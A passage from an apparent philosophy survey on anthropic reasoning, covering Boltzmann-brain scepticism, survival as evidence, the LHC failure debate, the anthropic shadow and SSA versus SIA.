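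But a randomly assembled brain need not have experiences like a human's. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) argues that most such brains would have disordered experiences, so a theory on which most observers are such brains makes an orderly experience very improbable. Suppose there are 10^50 experiences a random brain could have. The probability of E on LargeBB falls to 10^-50, and the evidence now favours SmallHuman by 10^24 to 1. You should conclude that you are human and that the universe is small, even though what you seem to have read suggests it is large. This conclusion is stable because misleading cosmology, though unlikely in a small universe, is still far more likely than a random brain happening to have this experience.

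Page's own calculation compares two cosmologies. Let N_O be the number of possible orderly experiences and N_D the number of disorderly ones. In the first cosmology there are only ordinary observers, and each orderly experience has probability 1/N_O. In the second, ordinary observers have each orderly experience n times, while Boltzmann brains have every experience, orderly or not, p times. After one orderly experience, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first cosmology is

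1 + pN_D / [(n + p)N_O].

The ratio stays close to 1 if Boltzmann brains are rare, because p is then small, and is close to 1 + N_D/N_O if they dominate. With a million disorderly experiences for every orderly one, the second cosmology would need a prior probability more than a million times that of the first to remain the more probable. Its prior may well be higher, because theories that predict Boltzmann brains are often simpler, but Page doubts that it could be that much higher. He agrees with Carroll that such theories are cognitively unstable, but he rejects them because they predict our observations badly, and thinks that this requires no extra principle.

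His argument depends on there being many more disorderly experiences than orderly ones. That is plausible, since there seem to be far more ways to jumble sights and sounds than to arrange them sensibly. But Saad, in *Lessons from the Void*, points out that nobody has said precisely what makes an experience disorderly. He also notes that the processes that produce conscious brains might favour orderly experience. For example, if a brain had to be well organised to be conscious, the ratio of disorderly to orderly experiences might be much smaller.

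Elga then considers a harder case for his view, in which the apparent evidence for a large universe is so strong that a human in a small one would be even less likely to get it than a random brain. LargeBB now beats SmallHuman, but there are other hypotheses on which E is misleading. You might be insane or a brain in a vat, or everyone you have met might be an actor in a conspiracy. These hypotheses start with low priors, but a conspirator who wants to deceive you is far more likely than chance to give you coherent experiences.

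The table adds 1,000 such rivals, each with a prior of one in a billion, to the two original hypotheses. It shows how probable E is on each hypothesis under four sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | On SmallHuman | On LargeBB | On each rival | What to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random brains have only human experiences | 10^-26 | 10^-20 | 10^-30 | LargeBB, with credence of about 0.999999 |
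| Random brains have a far wider range | 10^-26 | 10^-50 | 10^-30 | SmallHuman, with credence very close to 1 |
| The evidence for a large universe is also overwhelming | 10^-60 | 10^-50 | 10^-30 | One of the rivals, with credence of about 0.001 in each |
| The rivals also explain E very badly | 10^-60 | 10^-50 | 10^-70 | LargeBB, with credence very close to 1 |

Under the third set of assumptions, you should be sure that something is badly wrong, but your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be only about 5 in 10^15. This resembles the version of the Labelscramble case with many competing explanations. The fourth set resembles the version in which the woman has ruled out every alternative. Elga finds that set tremendously implausible, but he thinks the conclusion would be stable even there, for the same reason as in the pill bottle case.

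His model resolves the instability objection, provided that you can work out these probabilities. In the fourth case, you would be no better able to do so than someone whose drug had damaged her ability to calculate, because there is no particular reason to expect a random brain to be good at arithmetic. Your credence in LargeBB also stays below 1 on every set of assumptions, since none of its rivals started with a credence of zero.

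### If more observers count in a theory's favour

The number of Boltzmann brains doesn't affect this calculation as long as they dominate, because the model assumes a rule like SSA, as Elga acknowledges. Under SIA, the number of observers would matter too.

Suppose that the small universe contains 10^11 humans and the large one 10^100 Boltzmann brains, far fewer than in Carroll's universe B. With the probabilities in the second row of the table, we should expect 10^11 × 10^-26 = 10^-15 humans in the small universe to have experience E, and 10^100 × 10^-50 = 10^50 Boltzmann brains in the large one. SIA therefore favours LargeBB by 10^65 to 1. The wide range of random experience still counts against the large universe, but the number of observers outweighs it. Carroll makes the general point that SIA would cancel the standard argument against these cosmologies.

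Someone who accepts both SIA and the indifference step therefore seems bound to conclude that she is a Boltzmann brain, unless she gives universes of type B an absurdly small prior. She could have reached this conclusion before learning any cosmology, so her belief would not depend on the memories that it discredits, and this particular charge of instability would not apply to it. Most people will probably take this as another reason to reject SIA, which Carroll rejects because of the Presumptuous Philosopher.

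Carroll prefers the statistician Radford Neal's rule, under which you reason as if you were a random member of the set of observers who have exactly your data. You already know that your experience isn't jumbled, so the theory is no less likely to be true because it predicts many brains whose experience is jumbled. Page's argument then fails, and the original problem remains. So the reply to the sceptic that relies on disordered experience works only if you compare yourself with observers quite unlike you.

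That comparison also has strange consequences. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 10 per cent, there will be 10^11 humans in all of history, and we have arranged for a war to trigger the creation of 10^12 minds with jumbled experiences. Everyone's experience is orderly if there is no war, but only 1 observer in 11 has an orderly experience if there is one. A person who reasons as a random member of the whole population should therefore treat her own orderly experience as evidence against war, and lower her credence in war from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Elga aimed his objection at Carroll's zero prior, but the SSA-like rule in Elga's own model can lead to a milder form of the same result.

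### Evidence that comes through records

Wallace argues against cosmologies that imply that most observers are Boltzmann brains, without estimating what random brains experience. He distinguishes primary evidence, such as the brightness of distant supernovae, from proximal evidence, the records and testimony through which a physicist learns of the primary evidence. Such a cosmology also implies that the proximal evidence is probably worthless as a guide to the primary evidence.

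Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, set out the two assumptions of his proof. Let H be the cosmology, E the proximal evidence, and R the claim that E is a reliable guide to the primary evidence. The first assumption is that P(R | E and H) is very low, because the theory undermines the records. The second is that P(R | E) is very high, because we are not sceptics about science. Suppose that these probabilities are 0.001 and 0.99, and let h be P(H | E). Then

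0.99 = 0.001h + (1 − h) × P(R | E and not-H).

The last probability is at most 1, so h is at most about 0.01. Anyone who is 99 per cent confident that the records are reliable can therefore give the theory a credence of at most about one per cent.

Wallace therefore reaches Carroll's conclusion, that the apparent evidence does not support such theories, without giving them a prior of zero. But his proof shows which credences are consistent with each other, not which we should revise when they conflict. As Dogramaci and Schoenfield point out, a sceptic will deny that we should trust the records once we have seen their contents. They add that the proof doesn't cover every case, since it is hard to say what would serve as the records if someone looked up and saw a sky full of Boltzmann brains.

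### Keeping the cosmology and rejecting indifference

Dogramaci and Schoenfield would accept a large universe if the evidence favoured it, and still deny that they are Boltzmann brains. They assume that we have already answered traditional scepticism, so a person should be highly confident that she is an ordinary observer before she learns any cosmology. Suppose her prior for being a Boltzmann brain is 0.01. To raise this above one half, her evidence would have to be about 100 times as probable for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary observer. They argue that it is less probable for a Boltzmann brain, for much the same reason as Page gives. So her credence that she is a Boltzmann brain should fall, even if the evidence makes it almost certain that she lives in a universe full of them.

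They think the result is even clearer if evidence consists of what experience tells us about our surroundings, such as that there is an apple here. Knowing only that there is an apple somewhere in the universe would not help someone who wants to eat one. A Boltzmann brain is very unlikely to have an apple within reach, because it will almost certainly be in empty space.

This argument applies Bayes' theorem to the question "Am I a Boltzmann brain?" without first asking how large the universe is. It may fail to challenge Center Indifference. If a person accepts that principle and starts out 99 per cent confident that she is an ordinary observer, her prior for a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains must be no more than about 1 per cent. She can then accept the whole calculation and conclude, as Page does, that the universe is small. She has to reject Center Indifference if she wants to keep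 believing both that the universe is large and that she is an ordinary observer.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that she should. They prove, from that principle and one further assumption, that no evidence could make a person as much as 50 per cent confident that most beings with her evidence are Boltzmann brains, even if she supposes that she is an ordinary observer. They find this absurd, because if she is an ordinary observer, her telescope works, and she should be able to use it to find out what the universe contains. They also think the result is a problem for Carroll, because believing in a universe full of Boltzmann brains is not unstable if one supposes that one is not among them, so instability cannot explain why the evidence fails to support that belief.

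Pittard replies that Dogramaci and Schoenfield's case rests on subtle confusions and that the principle has no such consequences. Their further assumption does seem questionable. They assume that even if I were a Boltzmann brain, I should think it less than 50 per cent likely that most beings with my evidence are too, because my experience would then be random and my own case would be only one example. But if the choice is between Carroll's two universes, one example is enough. Universe A almost certainly contains no Boltzmann brains, so if I am one, I almost certainly live in universe B, where they are the overwhelming majority.

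The central result also looks less strange because supposing that one is an ordinary observer already favors some hypotheses about the universe over others. Imagine a lottery in which either half the tickets are red or only one in a million is. Drawing a red ticket is strong evidence that half are red. Likewise, if Center Indifference is true, "I am an ordinary observer" is very strong evidence against a universe in which almost nobody like me is one, and only extraordinary astronomical evidence could outweigh it.

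Dogramaci and Schoenfield also have an argument that does not depend on that assumption. They think the principle is attractive because it seems wrong to treat oneself as special, and they reply that a thought about myself can differ from the same thought about a random duplicate of me. If I suppose that I am a Boltzmann brain, I have to stop trusting my evidence, but I may go on trusting it if I suppose only that a randomly chosen duplicate of me is one. This difference is real, but it shows only that the two suppositions affect my other beliefs differently, which gives me no reason to think that I am the exception.

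### Misleading appearances

Both sides in that dispute assume that the danger is having to believe that one is a Boltzmann brain. Pittard thinks this assumption makes scepticism too easy to dismiss. He agrees with Dogramaci's earlier argument that nobody could rationally come to believe it through cosmology, since the belief would discredit the science it rests on. He reports that Ron Avni disagrees, holding that someone with strong apparent evidence for such a universe should think herself probably a Boltzmann brain, even though this defeats the evidence. Pittard thinks we should worry instead that our evidence may be misleading in some other way.

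Suppose cosmologists appear to agree that their best models predict a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains with experiences like yours. Pittard distinguishes three possibilities. First, the prediction may be true, in which case you are probably a Boltzmann brain if indifference is correct. Second, the scientists may really agree but the prediction may be false, in which case the science is misleading. Only in this case can you go on trusting your general picture of the world. Third, the prediction may be false and the scientists may not agree, in which case you are the victim of a conspiracy, a hallucination or something equally serious.

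At present it is easy to choose the second. Pittard concedes that cosmology is unsettled and that the apparent support for such a universe is too weak to cause much trouble. But he asks us to imagine that this support became as strong as the support for there being more than one galaxy. You might then find it easier to believe that you were wrong about what the scientists had said than that the whole scientific community had made a mistake. You would be in the third row of the table above, confident that something had gone wrong with your evidence without knowing what.

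One might object that this conclusion also undermines itself, since someone under such a deception may not be reasoning well. Pittard answers that many of these scenarios affect perception or memory but leave reasoning intact, so his argument is stable, unlike the original sceptical argument. He keeps the indifference step without requiring anyone to think that she is probably a Boltzmann brain. His argument also shows that Elga's answer to the charge of instability does not fully answer the sceptic. In his earlier draft, Elga himself says that being confident that something extremely fishy is going on seems almost as crazy as being confident that one is a Boltzmann brain.

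### Whether random brains are conscious

All these calculations assume that a Boltzmann brain with the same internal structure as yours would have the same experience. Saad calls this assumption phenomenal internalism and thinks that physicists should not have to rely on it. If no Boltzmann brain is conscious, you can infer from your own consciousness that you are not one. You can then accept a large universe without losing your reason for believing in it.

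He motivates the idea by imagining that, while you look at a blue triangle, a brain exactly like yours forms in the void. He asks why that brain should experience a blue triangle rather than something else or nothing. It has never seen one, has no body with which to respond to one, and belongs to no community whose members go into this state when they see one. On a "tracking" theory of consciousness, an internal state is an experience of blue only if, under the right conditions, it would vary with the presence of blue things. A Boltzmann brain's states do not track anything, so on this theory it has no experiences.

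But universes that produce lone brains also produce larger fluctuations, in which complete creatures live on complete planets. These creatures' internal states may well track their surroundings, so the theory would count them as conscious. They might be right about trees and tables, but their astronomical evidence would probably be worthless. Saad grants that the charge of instability therefore remains. He responds with a more radical theory, on which the facts about who experiences what depend on the state of the entire universe. Roughly, those facts are the ones given by the simplest interpretation of the universe on which its inhabitants know the most.

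This would protect the cosmology, but it has a serious drawback, because we would have to believe that whether a brain is conscious now can depend on what happens in the remote future. The inference from "I am conscious" to "I am not a Boltzmann brain" also relies on the theory being true. I can be certain that I am conscious, but if my credence in the theory is 0.9, the inference by itself cannot make me more than 90 per cent confident that I am not a Boltzmann brain.

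### Effective theories and universal priors

We could also accept the cosmology only where we have tested it. Maggiani approaches the problem through effective realism, which is roughly the view that a successful theory deserves belief only over the range of scales at which it works reliably. Engineers trust the equations for the flow of water without supposing that they describe individual molecules. Similarly, someone could believe our best cosmological model's account of the past 14 billion years and suspend judgement about what it implies for the next e^(10^122) seconds.

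That would block the first step of the sceptical argument without a special rule against self-undermining theories. But a person can suspend judgement about the extrapolation without having a very low credence in it. If her credence is still 0.1 given all her evidence, and she accepts the indifference step, she should be almost 10 per cent confident that she is a Boltzmann brain. To be sure that she is not, she would need a positive reason to think that the model fails in the distant future.

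The last kind of reply begins with the prior. If Dogramaci is right that not every coherent prior is rational, we need a way to choose among them. One candidate is the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives more probability to sequences of data that a short computer program can produce, and each extra bit in a program halves that program's contribution to the probability. We can apply this prior directly to a person's experiences to predict which experience is likely to come next.

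Suppose a short program reproduces all her experience so far by following regular laws. If the same program continues, she will go on having an ordinary life. A program that makes her surroundings dissolve at this particular moment also has to specify that moment. Picking out one moment from a trillion takes about 40 bits, so that program gets only about a trillionth as much weight. By this calculation, she should expect the room to still be there in a second, however many Boltzmann brains the universe contains.

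This fits the view in *Realism about the external world* that it is a mistake to ask which piece of matter one is. On that view, the indifference step has nothing to apply to, and one only has to predict one's experiences. A universal prior can therefore make a person very confident that her surroundings will persist, without requiring her to reject a large universe. But it does not make her certain, because the program on which everything dissolves still has positive probability. The prior also assumes that simple regularities will probably continue, which a thoroughgoing sceptic would dispute. And her expectation that the room will still be there leaves open whether the past she remembers happened.

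## Using one's own survival as evidence

A person who can trust her memory knows that she has survived until now, sometimes through danger. A game of Russian roulette shows what she can learn from that. A revolver is either empty or has one bullet in its six chambers, and the player thinks these equally likely. She spins the cylinder before each pull of the trigger, so a loaded revolver has a 5/6 chance of not firing each time. After she has survived ten pulls,

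P(loaded | ten survivals) = [0.5 × (5/6)^10] / [0.5 × (5/6)^10 + 0.5] ≈ 0.14.

After ten pulls, her credence that the revolver is loaded has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.14, and her chance of dying on the next pull from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 43. But before the first pull, she had a 42 per cent chance of dying within the ten, in which case she would not have been alive to update her credence.

A bystander who hears a shot becomes certain that the revolver was loaded, because an empty one cannot fire. He has a 58 per cent chance of ending with credence 0.14 and a 42 per cent chance of ending with credence 1, which averages to the 0.5 he started with. The player can only end with 0.14. Whenever a danger would make her survival less likely, the likelihood ratio is below 1, so surviving lowers her credence in the danger. She could find out that the revolver is loaded by opening it, but not by surviving.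 Surviving cannot make her certain that it is empty either, though after 50 pulls her credence that it is loaded should be only about 1 in 9,000. AIXI, a theoretical learning agent, likewise grows more confident that it will survive the longer it does.

She can reasonably conclude that her revolver is probably empty, even though the players who could have corrected her are dead. Suppose that 10,000 people play, half of them with empty revolvers. After ten pulls, all 5,000 with empty revolvers are alive, along with about 800 of the others. About 14 per cent of the survivors are holding a loaded revolver, so each survivor should put the chance that hers is loaded at about 14 per cent. A comment in the forum discussion *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same point about a player who has picked up one of two guns and survived firing it. She can conclude that she probably picked the safer one,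 although she would not be alive to judge if it had fired.

### "I could not have observed anything else"

In 1989 the philosopher John Leslie used a story about a firing squad to challenge some people's objection that survival is no evidence at all, because nobody can observe her own death. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and they all miss. The prisoner could say that there is nothing to explain, since if they had not missed he would not be there to wonder about it. Leslie thought this plainly inadequate, and that the prisoner should suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

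Elliott Sober defended the objection in the early 2000s, while criticising the argument that the universe must have a designer because its physical constants suit life so well. He held that the prisoner must take into account that he is alive to make the observation. Given that he is alive, the marksmen certainly missed, whether they meant to kill him or spare him. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so he learns nothing about their intentions, although a bystander would.

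Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2005 that Sober was mistaken about what counts as background information. Before the shots, the prisoner knows that if he observes any result, it will be a miss, but not that he will observe one. When he finds himself alive, he learns something that was far more likely if the marksmen meant to miss. If each marksman who tries to kill him has a one in ten chance of missing, the chance that all fifty miss is 10^-50. Even if he initially thought there was only a one in a million chance that they had orders to miss, he should now think it vastly more probable that they had such orders than that they tried to kill him and failed.

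Sober later accepted that the prisoner can reason this way, because he was alive before the shots and could have compared the probabilities then. He still thought the design argument was different, because nobody existed before the physical constants had their values. But prior existence does not seem to matter. Suppose a woman learns that a firing squad shot at her mother before she was conceived, and that every marksman missed. She could never have observed her mother's death, and she had no credences before the shots. It would still be odd if her mother's neighbours could conclude that the marksmen meant to miss but she could not, even though she knows everything they know.

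Sober's objection gets much of its appeal from a comparison with fishing. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) discusses a version in which Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns almost nothing about smaller fish. Thomas then supposes that Sarah knows someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. In that case the holes are good evidence that the pond contains no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

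He makes a similar point about diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack shows nothing about the diet. If he instead picks ten young people on the diet at random and they all reach 100, their survival shows a good deal about it. The prisoner is like someone in the second group, because nobody picked him for having survived. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that this kind of selection can affect any set of things, and that treating it as a special problem about observers is a mistake.

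### Failures of a particle collider

In September 2008 a mechanical fault damaged the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, shortly after physicists first switched it on. Some people had feared that its collisions would create a black hole or trigger a decay of empty space. Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, reported that many commenters explained the fault by saying that if the machine had worked, nobody would be here. Adapting an exercise from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, he asked how many times the machine would have to fail before his readers took this explanation seriously, and suggested 10, 20 or 50. If someone needs to see a hundred heads in a row before she suspects that a coin is fixed, that number shows how improbable she thought a fixed coin was at first.

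According to Practical Ethics, a blog at the University of Oxford, the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested as early as 1988 that if an accelerator failed every time someone tried to start it, this might be a sign that it destroyed the world whenever it worked. The blog estimated that 30 failures in a row, for unrelated reasons, would make some theory of this kind more than 50 per cent likely.

Z. M. Davis, one of Yudkowsky's commenters, calculated that it would take 13 failures of the collider to outweigh his starting odds of a billion to one against it being dangerous. He supposed that a safe collider would fail one time in five, and reasoned that survivors would always see a dangerous one fail. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 5, and 5^13 is about 1.2 billion.

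Another commenter, who wrote as simon, argued that failures should never raise the probability of danger. Let W be the hypothesis that the collider would destroy the world if it worked, and F the fact that it fails. Then

P(W | F) = P(F | W) × P(W) / P(F).

What would happen if the machine ran does not affect the chance of a loose cable or a helium leak. So P(F | W) = P(F), and the failure does not change the credence in W. Everyone's survival adds no further evidence, because it follows from the failure.

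Davis's calculation leaves out what survivors learn from being alive. Suppose a woman wakes after the first attempt to start the collider, not knowing whether it failed. If the collider is dangerous, she had only a one in five chance of waking, so her odds that it is dangerous should fall by a factor of 5. Then she reads in the newspaper that the attempt failed. Given that she is alive, failure was certain if the collider is dangerous and had a one in five chance if it is safe. Her odds therefore rise by a factor of 5, which is the only change Davis counted, and return to where they began. If the newspaper had instead reported a successful run, she would have been sure that such a run does not destroy the world. Neither report would leave her more worried than she was before the attempt.

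Benya Fallenstein, who agreed with simon, compared the survivors to a prisoner. Guards hold 10,000 people, and every morning they take away nine tenths of those who remain, chosen at random. Some prisoners think the guards free these people, and others think the guards shoot them. After the fourth morning only one prisoner is left. He is in an extraordinary position, but he was equally likely to end up in it on either theory, so he has learned nothing about what happened to the others.

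In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that he had relied on SSA without SIA, an approach he thought was wrong, though he had no better one. The economist Robin Hanson changed his mind and sided with simon and Fallenstein.

A long run of failures would still be evidence for hypotheses that make failure more likely than it would be by chance. Simon allowed that an unknown law of physics might both break the machine and make it dangerous, in which case the failures would be evidence of danger. Another commenter thought it more likely that a secret group was sabotaging the collider to save the world. The physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proposed that an influence from the future prevents machines from making many Higgs bosons. The discussion of another forum post, *Anthropically Blind*, uses the term "anthropic angel" for a mechanism that protects us from disasters. Someone who came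 to believe in one after a hundred failures would have less reason to fear the collider, because she would expect the next attempt to fail too. The collider produced its first collisions in 2009.

### The anthropic shadow

Geologists estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth partly by counting old craters. But they could never find evidence of an impact that had ended all life, because nobody would be alive to look for it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses its title as a name for the range of histories we could not observe. It argues that this shadow leads us to systematically underestimate how often the most destructive asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions occur.

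Suppose that a supervolcano has probability P of erupting in a given period, and that if it erupts, humanity survives with probability Q. There are two ways for humanity to be alive afterwards. Either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and people survived it, which has probability PQ. Given that people are alive, the probability that there was an eruption is therefore

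PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high, and this ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and his coauthors conclude that the historical record gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

Thomas accepts the formula but thinks it misleads people about what the record shows. In his version of the example, each generation of Earthlings faces the same chance P of an eruption, and Jack, who belongs to the nth generation, knows Q but not P. Jack learns from the rocks that a fraction f of the generations so far were preceded by an eruption. Thomas argues that if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to f, just as if he had tossed a coin n times and counted the heads.

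The argument has three steps.

1. The survival of n generations is evidence that P is low. For any value of P, the chance that no eruption ends life in that time is (1 − P + PQ)^n, which falls as P rises.
2. Given that life survived, the number of eruptions found is evidence for a value of P higher than f, because histories with few eruptions are the likeliest to have survivors. If Q is 0.1 and eruptions came before 1 generation in 11, this part of the evidence points to P = 1/2.
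3. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the total weight of the evidence. The factor (1 − P + PQ)^n cancels. If there were k eruptions, what remains is Q^k × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k), times the number of possible orders in which they could have come. Q^k is the same for every value of P, so Jack is left with the formula for k heads in n tosses, which is highest at P = k/n.

For example, suppose the chance of an eruption before each generation is 1/2 on a million planets and 1/11 on another million. Q is 0.1 on all of them. The table shows the expected number of each that are still inhabited in the eleventh generation.

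| | Chance of eruption 1/2 | Chance of eruption 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 eruption risks | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

As Ćirković and his coauthors say, a geologist on a surviving planet of the first kind will typically find too few eruptions. About 39 per cent of those planets have had exactly one, against 10 per cent of the second kind, so a single eruption favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1. But there are about 280 times as many surviving planets of the second kind, so a geologist who finds one eruption and does not know which kind of planet she lives on should favour the lower risk by about 72 to 1. She would reach the same odds if she tossed a coin eleven times and got one head.

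The survivors' estimates are therefore biased in the sense that, for any given true risk, surviving planets have had fewer eruptions on average than that risk would predict. *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes a similar bias on a planet whose sky changes colour with its history of catastrophes. People who see a blue sky underestimate the frequency of catastrophes on average, but once they have counted the catastrophes, the colour of the sky gives them no further information. The geologist's bias depends on the true risk, which she doesn't know. She cannot correct for it without also taking into account how rarely people survive a high risk.

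The same reasoning covers eruptions that would certainly be fatal, for which Q is 0. Jack is bound to find none in the past, and Thomas thinks he should conclude that P is close to 0, like someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times. His estimate may be a little too low, but so may hers.

If Jack did not know Q, he could also test how often eruptions kill everyone. Suppose the rocks show eight eruptions, all of which life survived. The probability of surviving all eight is Q^8, which is highest when Q is 1, so he should become more confident that eruptions of this kind are survivable. If he starts out thinking Q and P are unrelated, his estimate of P does not change, because the two appear in separate factors of the likelihood.

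### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas expects some readers to feel that Jack still differs from someone who tosses a coin, because Jack would not exist if an eruption had been fatal. So he compares Jack with Jill, whose civilisation on Mars is not threatened by the eruptions. She studies the Earth and learns everything Jack knows about its eruptions, but she would have been alive to record a fatal one.

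Jill clearly can treat the Earth's survival as evidence. If Jack cannot, the difference has to come from their evidence, yet they could know all the same facts about the two planets, including that Jack and Jill both exist. Each also knows "I am either Jack or Jill". The only difference left is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. There is one Jack and one Jill whatever the value of P, so Thomas thinks "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" should each have probability one half, and learning which is true gives no information about P.

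He connects Jill's case to an ordinary coin with the example of Jacob, whose dog sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. During one long series of tosses, the dog never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the coin's bias, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads. A fatal eruption corresponds to a bark. The one difference is that an eruption, unlike a bark, affects how many people will ever live.

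Several earlier studies tried to correct for the anthropic shadow. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall noted in 2019 that humanity has existed for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more likely if the yearly extinction risk is one in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that this comparison might be unfair if a species needs a very long time to produce anyone who can study its past. If it needs the full 200,000 years, anyone able to study the past will find that their species has survived that long, however high the risk. Thomas replies that the existence of such people is also evidence of a low risk. When he includes it, the ratio returns to a million to one.

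In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid relying on survival as evidence. They wanted to estimate how often something like a decay of empty space destroys a region of the universe. If such events were very frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They inferred, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that a region lasts at least 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculates that simply counting the 13.7 billion years our region has survived gives a minimum of 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

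### What SSA and SIA imply

Thomas's comparison of Jill with Jacob depends on a disputed assumption, because how a person treats self-locating evidence may affect her credence in an event that changes how many people will ever live. He thinks that someone in an ordinary situation, who knows who she is, should match her credence to the known chance. He finds it bizarre to ask what she should have believed before she knew who or when she was, and he would accept whatever answer follows. A defender of SSA starts instead from that earlier ignorance, treating herself as a random member of everyone who ever lives, and then learns which one she is.

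In a forum discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a commenter who writes as trammell says that the argument does not require SIA. His example starts with even odds that the chance of a fatal eruption at the end of each year is 1/2 or 1/10. Suppose also that the same number of people live in each year, and that the world ends after two years in any case. For someone alive in the second year, the credence in the higher risk should be

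(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36.

SSA and SIA agree here because every history that reaches a second year contains the same number of people. They differ if the world could last for three years, because the people of a third year are then more likely to exist under the lower risk. Credence in the higher risk is still 0.5 in the first year and 0.36 in the second under SIA, but 0.63 and 0.40 under SSA.

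SSA gives higher figures because a person chosen at random from everyone who ever lives is more likely to live in an early year if few people live later. Philosophers call this reasoning the Doomsday argument. If a low risk would probably lead to billions of years of history, the effect could be large enough to leave a survivor who accepts SSA more worried than she would be from geology alone. But she would already have this worry in the first year, before she had survived anything, and surviving that year reduces it. Jill has to make the same adjustment if her reference class includes the people of both planets, so the adjustment does not come from Jack's inability to observe a fatal eruption.

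### Later defences of the shadow

The shadow is full only if a person in the second year keeps a credence of 0.5 in the higher risk despite having survived. People usually defend this by supposing that there are many worlds. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay on the apparent good luck that has spared us a nuclear war, argues that if alternate versions of the Earth exist, a significant percentage of them have suffered a nuclear catastrophe. Some Earths would escape even if the risk were high, so on this view our escape is poor evidence that the risk is low.

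Ian Hacking and Roger White raised a difficulty for similar arguments about the origin of the universe. Applied to Earth's survival, the difficulty is that the existence of other worlds makes it likely that some Earth survives, but no more likely that this one does. A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that she could only have found herself on an Earth that survived, and would have called whichever one it was "this one".

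That answer works only if she compares herself just with survivors. Suppose there are vast numbers of Earths with the same unknown risk, either 1/2 or 1/10 as before, and at most two years of history. Under SIA, someone in the second year has credence 0.36 in the higher risk. Under SSA, with everyone on all the Earths as the reference class, her credence is about 0.41. It stays at 0.5 only under SSA with the reference class restricted to people in the second year, because everyone in that class has survived, whatever the risk.

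Such a restriction has the awkward result that a mother and daughter can know all the same history and still have to disagree about how dangerous the Cold War was. The mother lived through it, so she could have credences about the danger beforehand and should revise them by ordinary conditionalization when she survives. Her daughter, born afterwards, was never in danger from it and, under the restriction, may compare herself only with survivors.

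A commenter on *Anthropically Blind* describes a case where a disagreement like this seems right. Many worlds are fighting an enemy, and before each battle, each surviving world summons a random hero from elsewhere. One hero learns on arrival that this world has survived 1,079 battles. The commenter argues that this shouldn't reassure him much, because worlds that lost could not have summoned him, but that a native who has lived through all the battles has strong evidence that something is protecting her world. The hero is like a centenarian whom a researcher sought out. The daughter would be in his position if being born were like being summoned, with a fixed number of people distributed among whichever worlds survived. But in real life, fewer surviving worlds would mean fewer births.

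In the same discussion, another defender of the shadow imagines a player who faces two rounds of Russian roulette, with one bullet in an unknown number of chambers, and can stop after the first. She can use what she learns in the first round only if she survives it, so he suggests that survival should not affect her decision. Another participant replies that she has at least learned that the gun has more than one chamber. Her survival also makes a larger number of chambers more likely. If she thought two and six chambers equally likely, surviving the first round should raise her credence in six from 0.5 to 0.625, and her chance of dying in the second round then falls from 1/3 to about 0.29. The defender is right that she could have worked this out in advance and planned accordingly, but the plan is sensible only because it takes her survival into account.

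Turchin and two anonymous coauthors offer a different defence, arguing that the shadow makes our surroundings more fragile than they look. In their toy example, a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core has an even chance of exploding in every 100 million years and killing everything on the surface. The Earth would then have had about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of lasting 4.5 billion years. People on such a planet could still expect many millions of years more if nothing disturbed the reactor, but a small human action might set it off. They worry most about the climate, which might have a threshold beyond which the planet would heat up until people could not survive.

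They consider the objection from SIA that we are more likely to live in a universe where such disasters are rare. If the reactors in a second universe had a half-life of 200 million years, it would contain about six million times as many surviving planets as the first. They answer that every habitable planet may have some minimum level of danger, in which case SIA can favour only the safest of the universes that are really possible. This is correct, but it depends heavily on the prior. If we assign a probability of just one in a thousand to the core being stable, the Earth's survival raises the odds of stability to about 35 billion to 1. To stay worried about the reactor, we would need to have been almost certain from the start that no planet has a stable core.

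The warning about new kinds of action is more persuasive, but it doesn't depend on the shadow. The Earth's survival for 4.5 billion years is weak evidence about what would happen if people did something that had never been done before, and Jill could say the same from Mars. Similarly, the collider's failures were uninformative because nobody had yet tried the experiment whose result was in doubt.

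### Existing now as evidence of other lives

In 2021 the philosopher Michael Huemer applied this kind of reasoning to the fact that a person is alive. He argued that if the past is infinite, you have probably lived before and will live again. If the past is infinite and a person can live only once, your life could have fallen in any of infinitely many earlier centuries, and the probability that it would fall in this one is zero. If people can live repeatedly, the probability that you would be alive now is greater than zero. You are alive now, so either the past is finite or people can live more than once.

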